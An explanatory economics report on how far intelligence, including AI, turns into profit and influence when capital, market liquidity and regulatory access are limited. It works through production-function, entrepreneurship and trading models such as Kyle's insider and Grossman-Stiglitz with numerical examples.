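# Cognitive Ability, Capital and Market Access as Sources of Real-World Influence

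## What ability, capital and market access mean here

People, firms and AI systems differ in how well they reason and predict, how much money they control, and which markets they can trade in. Better thinkers sometimes end up with more money or power, but a correct prediction earns nothing if the person who makes it has nothing to stake on it, or if everyone else has already made the same prediction. How much of the gain comes from the thinking and how much from the thinker's resources is a question for economics, psychology and AI research.

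Cognitive ability means skill at reasoning, learning and predicting, measured apart from the money or authority of whoever has it. Capital means money and the machines, computers and stock it buys. Market access means being allowed and able to trade, sell, borrow or hold an account on ordinary terms. Influence is the ability to change what happens in the world, and is usually measured by profit, wealth, market share and control over other people's decisions.

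Money counts as both capital at the start of a period and influence at the end, so the report has to explain the change in between. This overlap is hard to avoid. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. It counts money, energy and computing power as resources that increase an agent's power whatever the agent wants, though it acknowledges that this takes a good deal of idealisation.

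### Why "the ability to achieve goals" will not do

Much writing on AI uses "intelligence" for something broader than cognitive ability. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten definitions, most of them by psychologists, and summarized what they had in common by defining intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. Their definition is still a standard candidate, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares it with its rivals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, likewise calls anything that achieves its goals effectively intelligent, regardless of how it works internally.

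Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments doesn't help explain who gains influence. Under that definition, people who want wealth show intelligence by getting it and a lack of intelligence by failing, so the more intelligent gain more by definition. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical gift. If Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars, that person can achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say that the person had become cleverer.

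A gift of money is less of a problem for the mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In that version, the agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and its score is a weighted average of the reward it collects across all computable environments, with simple environments weighted most heavily. A bank balance would be part of the environment, not the agent. But an average over all these environments is a poor guide to what a given mind will earn in the actual economy with the money it has.

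There are several ways to separate intelligence from an agent's other resources. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* divides an agent's results by the resources it used to get them. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a forum essay, treats intelligence as one subset of the things that help an agent reach its goals, alongside wealth, physical strength, connections and charisma. The simplest way is to list the mental skills themselves, as 52 experts did in a joint statement that Legg and Hutter also reproduce. Their list includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter regard such skills as causes and intelligence as their effect. This report uses "cognitive ability"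 for the skills only, because whether they produce that effect is the question in doubt.

The causes are harder to measure separately from money than to define. Standard intelligence tests give stable results and predict school performance well. But Legg and Hutter point out that most of them test what a person knows and can solve at the time, not how fast the person learns. A fast learner with little schooling may therefore score low. To that extent, test scores also reflect the family's capital.

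### Prices, edges and prediction markets

A market price is the amount at which some people are currently willing to sell and others to buy. Its connection with knowledge is clearest on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives a hypothetical example in which a trader pays $0.75 for a contract on more than 8 inches of snow in New York City on 15 March 2026, 10 inches fall, and the contract pays out. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, interpret such a price as a probability, here 75%. They assume that traders do not mind the risk, which they consider reasonable for small sums.

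An edge is the expected profit per unit staked that comes from having a more accurate probability estimate than the one implied by the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if heavy snow falls costs $0.75, and one forecaster knows the true chance is 78.75%. The contract is worth $0.7875 to her on average, so she expects to make 3.75 cents on every 75 cents staked, an edge of 5%. On any single contract, she still either gains a third of her stake or loses all of it.

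Ability gives less of an advantage when other people are also well informed. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market "efficient" if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition pushes prices toward this state. Traders who see a sign of higher future value buy, and their buying raises the price until no one can profit further from the sign. In an efficient market, then, using the available information earns nothing extra after costs, however intelligently one uses it. The strong form of market efficiency is an ideal because it requires that gathering information and trading on it cost nothing, as Fama (1991) states in a second *Efficient Capital Markets*.

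Wolfers and Zitzewitz doubt that prediction markets are literally efficient, but the ones they examined were hard to improve on. In the final week of the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, missed the main parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. The last Gallup polls missed by 2.1 points. A trader whose only skill was reading those polls would have found little to correct in the market's prices.

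### From a thought to a result

To turn a good idea into influence, a person must notice what others have missed, have the means to act on it, be allowed to act, survive until the result comes in, and keep the gain.

An episode that Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount shows how ability, capital and market access can exist separately. In the summer of 2003 TradeSports, an offshore betting exchange, listed a contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter left DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by the end of August. Early prices implied a chance of about 40%. On 31 July the first reports quoting Pentagon insiders on a coming resignation appeared, and the price jumped to around $80 within minutes, hours before the news was widely known. When no resignation followed, the price drifted back towards $50. The contract closed at $96 on 12 August, the day Poindexter announced that he would resign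 on the 29th.

A trader had to spot the opportunity within minutes, then hold on for longer. One who bought at $80 was right, but her stake lost more than a third of its value before the letter came. She could wait if the money was her own. If she had borrowed it and the lender wanted it back when the price was $50, she would have taken a loss on a correct forecast. Waiting matters on ordinary markets too. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2013) describes share and bond prices as unpredictable over the next few days or weeks but broadly foreseeable over longer periods, so profiting from this kind of foresight takes time.

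Permission depends partly on law. In the United States, Dechert notes, members of the public may trade event contracts only on a registered exchange, while parties the law considers more financially sophisticated may also trade privately. The proposed rule that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued in June 2026, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), set out how the commission would decide which contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, unlawful acts or gaming are contrary to the public interest and may not be traded. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the commission approved a final rule on 4 December. Someone who is good at predicting wars may therefore find no exchange that lists contracts on them. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026)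 reports that a separate rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. Permission is also partly commercial, since banks, brokers and customers can turn people away for their own reasons.

Inventors do not always keep the gains from their inventions. Patel (2026) recalls in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor.

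Greater intelligence directly improves a person's ability to notice opportunities. It also helps them survive financially when survival depends on how much they choose to stake rather than on a lender's patience. Otherwise, its effect depends on other people, such as the investor who must be convinced, the official who grants the licence, and the partner who might otherwise take the profit. A more intelligent person may handle these people better, but how much better is an empirical question.

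### Two forecasters with the same edge

Suppose two forecasters, one with $1,000 and the other with $10 million, have the same 5% edge on bets that each take a month to settle. The market's liquidity, the amount one can buy or sell near the current price, is only $50,000 a month. Beyond that, a buyer's own orders push the price up, an effect traders call price impact.

Expected profit is the edge multiplied by the stake, and the stake cannot exceed the smallest of three amounts: the forecaster's own money, what the market can absorb, and the exchange's limit. The poorer forecaster can stake at most $1,000, so she expects at most $50 in the first month. The richer one has $10 million, 10,000 times as much, but the market can absorb only $50,000 of it. He therefore expects $2,500, 50 times what she expects, and the other $9.95 million goes unused. If the market could absorb all his money, he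 would expect $500,000.

Capital binds her, and liquidity binds him. The difference shows when one condition changes and the others stay put.

| What changes | Expected first-month profit with $1,000 | Expected first-month profit with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $2,500 |
| The edge doubles to 10% | $100 | $5,000 |
| The forecaster's own money doubles | $100 | $2,500 |
| The market absorbs $100,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
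| The exchange caps each trader at $500 | $25 | $25 |

The last row has a real counterpart. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote, the Iowa exchange limited every trader to positions of $500, so a rich trader could invest no more than someone with $500. A $50,000 ceiling is also plausible. They put typical turnover on a single event at tens of thousands of dollars in Iowa and hundreds of thousands on TradeSports, compared with hundreds of millions in the contracts on economic statistics that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran. The same edge is therefore worth very different amounts in these markets. Prediction markets have grown a great deal since then, and the CFTC counted more than $25 billion of trading on its registered markets in 2025.

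The example also shows a problem with dividing results by resources. Dividing each forecaster's profit by their total money gives her 5% and him 0.025%, which would make her 200 times as intelligent. They score the same, as they should, when profit is divided by the money staked instead, but making that correction requires already knowing which resources contributed to the result.

If the poorer forecaster reinvested everything and her money grew by exactly 5% each month, she would pass $50,000 in the 81st month, after nearly seven years, and liquidity would then limit her bets too. But real returns vary from month to month. If she put everything on one snow contract at a time, she would have about a one in five chance each month of losing it all, so she would need to spread her money over many separate bets to come close to that steady growth.

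### Three candidate answers

One possible answer is that ability leads to capital and market access. Able people start small, reinvest, persuade investors and find opportunities that others miss, so a lack of money delays them but doesn't stop them. Some arguments about superintelligent AI similarly claim that a system that outthinks people in nearly every domain would eventually obtain whatever else it needed. If this is right, starting wealth should matter less over time, and giving money to an able person should mostly speed up what would have happened anyway.

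Alternatively, ability may be worth little without capital and market access. On this view, good ideas are fairly common or prices already reflect them, while money, customers and permission are scarce. Making people cleverer without changing their capital or access should then have little effect, and a grant of money should help people of average ability about as much as very able people.

The remaining answer is that they multiply each other. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* suggests this when it describes intelligence as a power "amplified by the resources at its disposal." Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Edge and stake are complements, because one more percentage point of edge is worth $10 a month to the forecaster with $1,000 and $500 a month to the one with $10 million. If influence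 in general works like this, equal gains in ability should widen the gap between rich and poor.

These three answers are hard to tell apart. If ability and capital multiply each other, able people with almost no capital will have almost no influence, so a study of them will look much the same whether ability contributes little or only matters when combined with capital. To distinguish these cases, a study has to vary both ability and capital. The time span matters too, since resources may limit a forecaster in her first month but not in her seventh year. Money can also buy ability. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* mentions paying for courses, or retiring early to learn full-time. A finding that cleverer people are richer is therefore, on its own, compatible with all three answers.

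## Theory of production when intelligence grows and other inputs do not

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is the physical input, such as machines, materials and manual labour, and I is intelligence, the total amount of thinking that goes into production, whether from better minds or more of them. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the physical input counts. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to the physical input, a producer who minimises costs will use about σ% more thinking per unit of physical input.

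Suppose the weights are equal (τ = 0.5) and P stays at 1 while I grows. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 2I/(1 + I). Raising intelligence from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to about 1.8, and output stays below 2 however much intelligence grows. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5√I)². The same increase in intelligence raises output to about 4.3, and output has no upper limit. In the borderline case of σ = 1, Y = √(P × I).

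| Intelligence (I), with P = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | none | none |

With this function, economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. This definition of complements is stricter than the earlier one, since even at σ = 2, raising I from 1 to 10 roughly doubles the output gained from a little more physical input. When one input is fixed, output can grow without limit only if σ is at least 1.

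The elasticity also affects how output is divided between the suppliers of intelligence and the owners of the physical input. In a competitive market, each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output. With I at 1, the suppliers of intelligence collect half of output, or 0.5. If I rises to 10 and σ is 0.5, they collect only 9% of output, or about 0.17, so they earn less in total for supplying ten times as much. If σ is 2, they collect 76%, or about 3.3. These figures assume that many sellers compete to supply intelligence. A single firm with ten times the intelligence of everyone else could demand more, so the figures fit a world where intelligence is plentiful better than one where a single party has an advantage.

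### A model in which intelligence saturates

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) applied the CES function to a whole economy with two sectors. The intelligence sector covers tasks people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers tasks that require someone to be there in person, including surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought those take. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the two. AI replaces workers fairly easily in the intelligence sector, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.2. Machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector, where the elasticity is 0.6, because robots are getting cheaper far more slowly than AI.

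The elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs is also 0.6 in their baseline. If the physical sector is fixed, output therefore has a ceiling no matter how fast AI grows, which they call "intelligence saturation." For example, a car factory with a perfect controller would waste nothing but would still need steel, rubber and energy.

In the simulations, output rises as AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks. If the stocks of AI and physical capital stay the same, wages rise and then fall. At first AI makes everyone's work more productive, but later displaced workers move into physical jobs and push down wages in those jobs. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off.

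These conclusions depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. When they raised the elasticity to 1.33, with AI doubling every two years, wages dipped before full automation and then grew without limit. They built the model partly to show that economists who expect mild effects and AI researchers who expect explosive growth may be assuming different elasticities.

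Even at 0.6, the ceiling can be high. Its height depends on the weight τ, which Kording and Marinescu set at 0.2 to illustrate the rise and fall in wages, not to fit data. With their baseline values, the formula gives an output of about 4.4 once AI does every intelligence task, and a ceiling of about 13.9. More AI alone could then triple output, and the stock of AI would have to grow more than eightyfold to bring output within 10% of the ceiling. So intelligence can change the economy enormously before it saturates in this sense.

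As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu cite the computer boom. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, although the price of computing halved roughly every two years. This fits their model, but it would also fit if the computers of the time were a poor replacement for human thought, so that intelligence (I) grew much more slowly than computing power.

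### An entrepreneur who can borrow only a multiple of current wealth

For one person starting a business, capital may be scarce because lenders will not provide enough of it. Evans and Jovanovic (1989), in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, modelled someone with entrepreneurial ability θ and wealth z who can invest at most λz, a fixed multiple of that wealth. A business with capital k earns θk^α on average, where α is between 0 and 1. The entrepreneur chooses k to maximize θk^α − rk, where r is one plus the interest rate. The best choice is (θα/r)^(1/(1 − α)) if the limit allows it, and λz if it does not. Abler people want more capital, so among people with equal wealth the ablest are the most likely to hit the limit.

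Suppose output is ability times the square root of capital (α = 0.5), both are measured in units of $10,000, and the interest rate is zero. Someone with an ability of 2 would invest $10,000, produce $20,000 and keep $10,000 after repaying the capital.

| Ability | Finance | Capital | Output | Left after repaying capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | free | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | free | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
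| 4 | capital fixed at $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 8 | free | $160,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| 8 | capital fixed at $10,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 |

Doubling an entrepreneur's ability quadruples output if they can borrow as much as they want. Each dollar produces twice as much, so it becomes worth investing four times as much, which doubles output again. If capital is fixed, output only doubles. The limit on capital reduces profit by less than output at first, because the constrained entrepreneur also has less to repay. It reduces profit by a quarter at an ability of 4, but by more than half at 8.

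Evans and Jovanovic estimated the model on about 1,500 white American men who were wage workers in 1976 and either wage workers or self-employed in 1978. They estimated that a man could invest at most about 1.5 times his initial assets in a new business, so he would need nearly $27,000 of his own to invest $40,000. Richer men were more likely to start businesses, even though the estimated correlation between assets and entrepreneurial ability was negative.

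Their result supported the economist Frank Knight's view that entrepreneurs must bear most of their own risk, over Joseph Schumpeter's view that others would usually bear it through capital markets. But Evans and Jovanovic inferred the distribution of ability from who started businesses and what they earned, so θ is a talent for business, which may not be the same as a high test score. They also assumed that everyone faces the same multiple and that nobody defaults, and they called for further work to see whether the estimates held up.

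A limit proportional to wealth would leave many people who start businesses with nothing to invest, because they have more debts than assets. Lee (2017), in *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, added credit borrowing to the model. In his estimates, household wealth no longer affects whether people start a business, but the loss from investing too little once they have started remains large. Experiments that give entrepreneurs money, covered later, test this more directly.

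In Evans and Jovanovic's formula, ability (θ) also has no upper limit and multiplies output, so someone with a fixed $10,000 could earn any sum if θ were high enough. That may be harmless when comparing shopkeepers, but it rules out the possibility that worries Kording and Marinescu, that a mind far above the human range would run out of ways to earn more from $10,000.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

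In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people thinking about advanced AI should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. His analogy is an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

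He lists five factors that may limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments constrain what people may do or are willing to do. Clinical trials are one of his examples.
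- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei's list of factors that limit intelligence does not include money. He assumes an AI that already runs as millions of copies in a datacentre and can order materials and direct experiments, so it starts with a great deal of capital and much of the market access it needs. He asks what intelligence can do once someone has paid for it, which leaves open whether a clever system with little money could achieve as much.

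Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. In the short run, he expects the other factors to hold intelligence back a great deal. Over time, he thinks, it "increasingly routes around the other factors," though it cannot get around physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or help improve how clinical trials work. In terms of the production function, clever people would either find ways to produce more P or redesign the task so that it needed less. This argument seriously weakens any ceiling calculated with P fixed, but it leaves largely open how long these changes would take, which Amodei regards as the key question.

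His best evidence comes from biology. He argues that most progress there depends on a small number of discoveries, often made by the same few people, and that many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The delay suggests that ideas were scarcer than equipment in the case of CRISPR. But people remember the neglected ideas that worked, so such examples cannot show how many others remain undiscovered.

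Some readers of Amodei's essay thought he had been too cautious. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks could not be worked around, given that AI might put more intellectual work into a problem than our whole civilisation has put into any topic. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

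Amodei expects AI to improve AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will still limit the results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better software could make AI much more capable on existing chips. If so, the supply of new chips would matter less for producing intelligence. But if intelligence and physical inputs are complements in the rest of the economy, faster growth in intelligence would bring output to its ceiling sooner without raising that ceiling.

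### Tasks where good human performance may already be near the limit

Performance on some tasks may have a ceiling even if every other input is plentiful. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, discussed this possibility in 2026 and quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that human limitations leave AI less room to do better in most real-world tasks than in chess. In many of these tasks, they think, chance makes some error unavoidable and people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

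François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI capability, argued in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than "making the tower taller." He accepts that clever people have not quite reached the bound and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

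Some forecasting error is unavoidable. Suppose the available information puts the chance of an event at 70%, and the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of 0.21. A good forecaster who says 65% averages 0.2125, only about 1% more, so greater intelligence could improve the forecast almost no further on this measure.

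Even with a ceiling on accuracy, the perfect forecaster can make a lot of profit if the market makes the same mistake as the good forecaster and will take large enough bets. For example, if a contract that pays $1 costs 65 cents and its true value is 70 cents, the perfect forecaster has an expected return of nearly 8% on every bet.

The 70% limit also applies only to the information in hand. Someone with a private poll might correctly say 90%. Collecting more data can raise the limit on a forecast's accuracy, but only slowly in chaotic systems. If small errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days, and thinking harder about the old measurements extends it by even less.

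It is hard to dispute that some forecasting error is unavoidable. The claim that people are already near the minimum is much less secure, because nobody can observe the true probability of an election result and compare forecasts with it. A better forecaster would show that the minimum was lower than it had seemed, which is why AI results in forecasting tournaments matter.

### Copying instead of greater intelligence

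Training a surgeon produces one surgeon, but developers can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as their chips allow. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, so that doubling computing power more than doubles output.

The argument assumes that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much output. It also assumes that computing power spent on training can replace computing power spent on running the model, so that with ten times as much training, the same output takes 10^c times less computing power to run. Output is then proportional to R × T^c, where R is the computing power used to run the model and T is the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c = 1, doubling the number of chips quadruples output, because it doubles both R and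 T.

Epoch AI acknowledges that compute for training a model can be traded against compute for running it only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and that at some point more training stops helping with a given task. It also leaves out the possibility that prices may fall when AI produces much more of something.

The assumption about copies matters more here, because twice as many copies produce twice as much only if they don't all need the same scarce laboratory, customer or licence. In the earlier CES example, suppose that doubling the chips quadruples intelligence from 1 to 4 while the physical input stays at 1. Output rises to 1.6 if σ is 0.5 and to 2.25 if σ is 2, so doubling the computing power more than doubles output only in the second case. Copying is a strong reason to expect a great deal of intelligence, but it doesn't change the elasticity of substitution between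 intelligence and the physical input.

Copying AI models also makes cognitive work something money can buy. A firm that wants a thousand copies has to pay for the chips and electricity to run them, so two firms with the same model but different budgets can do very different amounts of cognitive work. The line between ability and capital is therefore less clear for AI than for people.

On Noahpinion, Smith makes copying part of a broader argument that AI could bring large gains even if it never becomes much more intelligent than the best individual human. It could do so by combining humanlike thought with a computer's speed, memory and capacity for data. It might find patterns too complicated for any person to understand or explain, as language models seem to have done with grammar and conversation. He calls these patterns "cloud laws" and suggests there may be others in economics or the physics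 of turbulence. Language is good evidence that one such pattern exists, but he makes fairly clear that the others are a guess.

Smith's example from manufacturing is refining rare earth metals. Doing this cheaply depends on many small techniques that Chinese firms have built up over four decades and that no single employee knows in full. Smith imagines an American refiner fitting its workers with smart glasses and its plant with sensors, then using AI to suggest a series of small improvements. This requires a refinery, workers who agree to wear the glasses, and enough money to pay for failed experiments, but it doesn't require a genius.

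## Theory of markets and why a correct prediction may earn little

A trader needs only money and an account to act on a good prediction, so financial markets should be one of the easiest places to turn thinking into profit. But many other people are trying to do the same, and they may already have moved the price. Her own orders will move it further, and she may run out of money before the price moves as she predicted.

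### Why some reward for research must remain

If prices already contained all available information, anyone could get the benefit of research by looking at prices. Nobody would then pay for research, so prices would never contain its results. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) built a model around this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a cost c learns part of the risky asset's return in advance, but the rest is unpredictable. Traders who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so they can't be sure whether a high price reflects good news or low supply.

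As more traders pay for research, the price follows their information more closely and the research gives them less of an advantage. Traders stop paying once the advantage only just covers the cost. If some traders do the research and others don't, this happens when

Var(return | price) / Var(return | research) = e^(2ac)

The left side compares the uncertainty of a trader who sees only the price with that of a trader who has done the research. On the right, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of the research. If ac is 0.1, the trader who sees only the price faces 22% more variance than the one who has done the research. If the cost halves, the gap falls to about 10.5%. Random supply doesn't appear in the formula because more randomness attracts more researchers until the price is as informative as before.

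Every trader in this model faces the same research cost, but the reasoning can be extended to one trader with a lower cost. If research usually costs $10,000, the advantage from it must be worth about $10,000. A trader who can do the same research for $100 therefore gains about $9,900. If everyone's cost then falls to $100, more people do the research until the advantage is worth only $100, and the first trader's extra gain disappears.

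Very cheap research can also eliminate trading. Grossman and Stiglitz found that when the cost is low enough for everyone to be informed, they all hold the same beliefs and have no reason to trade with one another, so a good predictor has nobody to trade against.

Capital does not affect these results, because the model assumes an attitude to risk that makes the amount a trader buys independent of her wealth. The model also assumes that each trader is too small to move the price. That assumption fits poorly for an unusually able researcher who knows something that others cannot find out, however much they spend. Although no rival can compete away her advantage, her own orders can eliminate it by moving the price.

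### How an informed trader moves the price against herself

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, considered a trader who knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth. He called her the insider, but the mathematics is the same if she worked it out by being clever. She trades alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, and market makers, who take the other side of everyone's orders. One round of trading goes as follows:

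1. The insider learns the value. Everyone else knows only that it comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σv.
2. The insider and the noise traders place their orders at the same time. The noise traders' orders add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of σu shares.
3. The market makers see the total but not who ordered what. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the value, so they break even on average.

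Heavy net buying could come from noise traders or from the insider acting on good news. The market makers therefore raise the price by σv/(2σu) for each share of net buying, which is half a cent if σv is $10 and σu is 1,000 shares. Suppose they expect the asset to be worth $100, but the insider knows it is worth $110.

| Shares the insider buys | Expected price | Expected profit per share | Expected profit |
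|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102.50 | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $105.00 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $107.50 | $2.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $110.00 | $0 | $0 |

She does best by buying 1,000 shares, which moves the price halfway from the expected value to the true value. If the share were worth $120, she would buy 2,000 and expect to make $20,000. If it were worth exactly $100, she would not trade. Averaged over the bell curve, her profit is half of σv times σu, or $5,000. *Kyle 1985*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives the same formula.

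The insider can't increase this $5,000 by being cleverer, because she knows the value and is already trading the most profitable amount. To earn more, she would need a share whose value was more uncertain, or more noise trading to conceal her orders. Her whole profit comes from the noise traders, who lose $5,000 on average. If their orders doubled in size, she could double hers without moving the price any further, and would make twice as much.

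The insider can also earn more by spreading out her orders. Kyle solved a version of the model in which trading continues throughout the day and noise orders arrive gradually. Her expected profit is then exactly twice as large, or $10,000 if the day's noise orders have the same standard deviation of 1,000 shares. By the end of the day, the price has reached the true value and she can no longer profit from what she knows.

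Kyle's insider has as much money as she needs, which is $105,000 to buy 1,000 shares at $105 each. With only $10,000, she could buy about 100 shares at around $100.50 each and would expect to make about $950, if the market makers still set prices as though she had no such limit. As with the two forecasters in the first section, more money would help her only up to a point, but her $105,000 limit comes from other people's suspicion that she knows something.

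The exact figures depend on the bell-curve assumption. When an asset can have only a few possible values, as with a yes-or-no contract, the insider generally has to randomise her orders to avoid revealing what she knows.

### Better predictions, and more people who have them

Most predictions are far from perfect. If a signal explains a quarter of the variance in the share's value, the best estimate based on it has a standard deviation of $5, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. Kyle's proof still holds with $5 in place of $10, and the expected profit is then $2,500.

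By the same reasoning, a signal that explains only 1% of the variance earns $500, a tenth of what perfect knowledge would earn. Raising the share explained from 25% to 100% only doubles the profit, so the marginal returns to intelligence fall in this example.

Competition reduces profit much faster. Suppose N traders all know the exact value, and each chooses the best order given what the others do. Solving Kyle's equations for this case gives each trader an expected profit of σvσu/((N + 1)√N).

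| Traders with the same perfect information | Expected profit each | Expected profit in total | Share of the uncertainty removed by the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $2,357 | $4,714 | 67% |
| 10 | $287 | $2,875 | 91% |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | 99% |

A lone insider holds back because every extra share she buys makes her other shares more expensive. When ten traders know the share's value, most of the benefit of one trader's restraint goes to the other nine, so all of them buy more aggressively. If the share is worth $110, they buy a total of about 3,160 shares and push the expected price to about $109.

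A predictive system can earn its owner less if everyone can rent it. If ten customers use the same perfect prediction, none of them should pay more than $287 for it, and the owner can collect at most $2,875. A single customer with exclusive use would pay up to $5,000. The owner of a system far ahead of its rivals therefore has good reason to trade with it privately or sell it to very few people.

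If the owner instead rents the system to anyone for $20 per trade, customers keep joining until there are about 62 of them. Each then makes about $20 before rent and almost nothing after it, much as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Noise traders benefit most, because their total expected loss falls from $5,000 to about $1,250.

Customers would compete away less of the profit if they combined the rented prediction with private information or used it on different assets. The formula also assumes that everyone gets the prediction at the same time. A later section covers market records on how quickly real trading signals lose their value.

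### Why a trader can be right and still run out of money

In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys something in one market and sells the same thing at a higher price in another, with no risk and no money of her own. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that real arbitrage nearly always needs capital and is usually risky. Their example uses two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds, one traded in London for DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt for DM245,000.

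A trader buys in London at DM240,000, sells in Frankfurt at DM245,000 and puts down deposits totalling DM6,500. If both prices move to DM242,500, she collects DM2,500 from each exchange and gets her deposits back. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, the Frankfurt exchange immediately charges her DM5,000. If she can't pay, she has to close the trade at a loss, like the borrower in the Poindexter example, even though the gap between the prices has doubled and the trade is more attractive than when she started.

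Many specialists trade with other people's money, which makes waiting harder. Their clients often can't judge a strategy directly, partly because the specialists keep it secret so that others can't copy it. When a trade loses money, a client can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or unskilled. Shleifer and Vishny show that it can be rational for clients to withdraw money after a loss, even if the loss came from a widening price gap that has raised the trade's expected return.

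In their numerical example, restated in millions of dollars, an asset will certainly be worth $100 million in the end, but pessimistic investors would currently value it at $70 million. Specialists who know its final value invest their full $20 million and raise its market value to $90 million. Then the pessimism deepens, and without the specialists the asset would be worth $60 million. The specialists lose money on their holdings and clients withdraw some of what remains, so their funds shrink to about $16.4 million and the market value falls to about $76.4 million.

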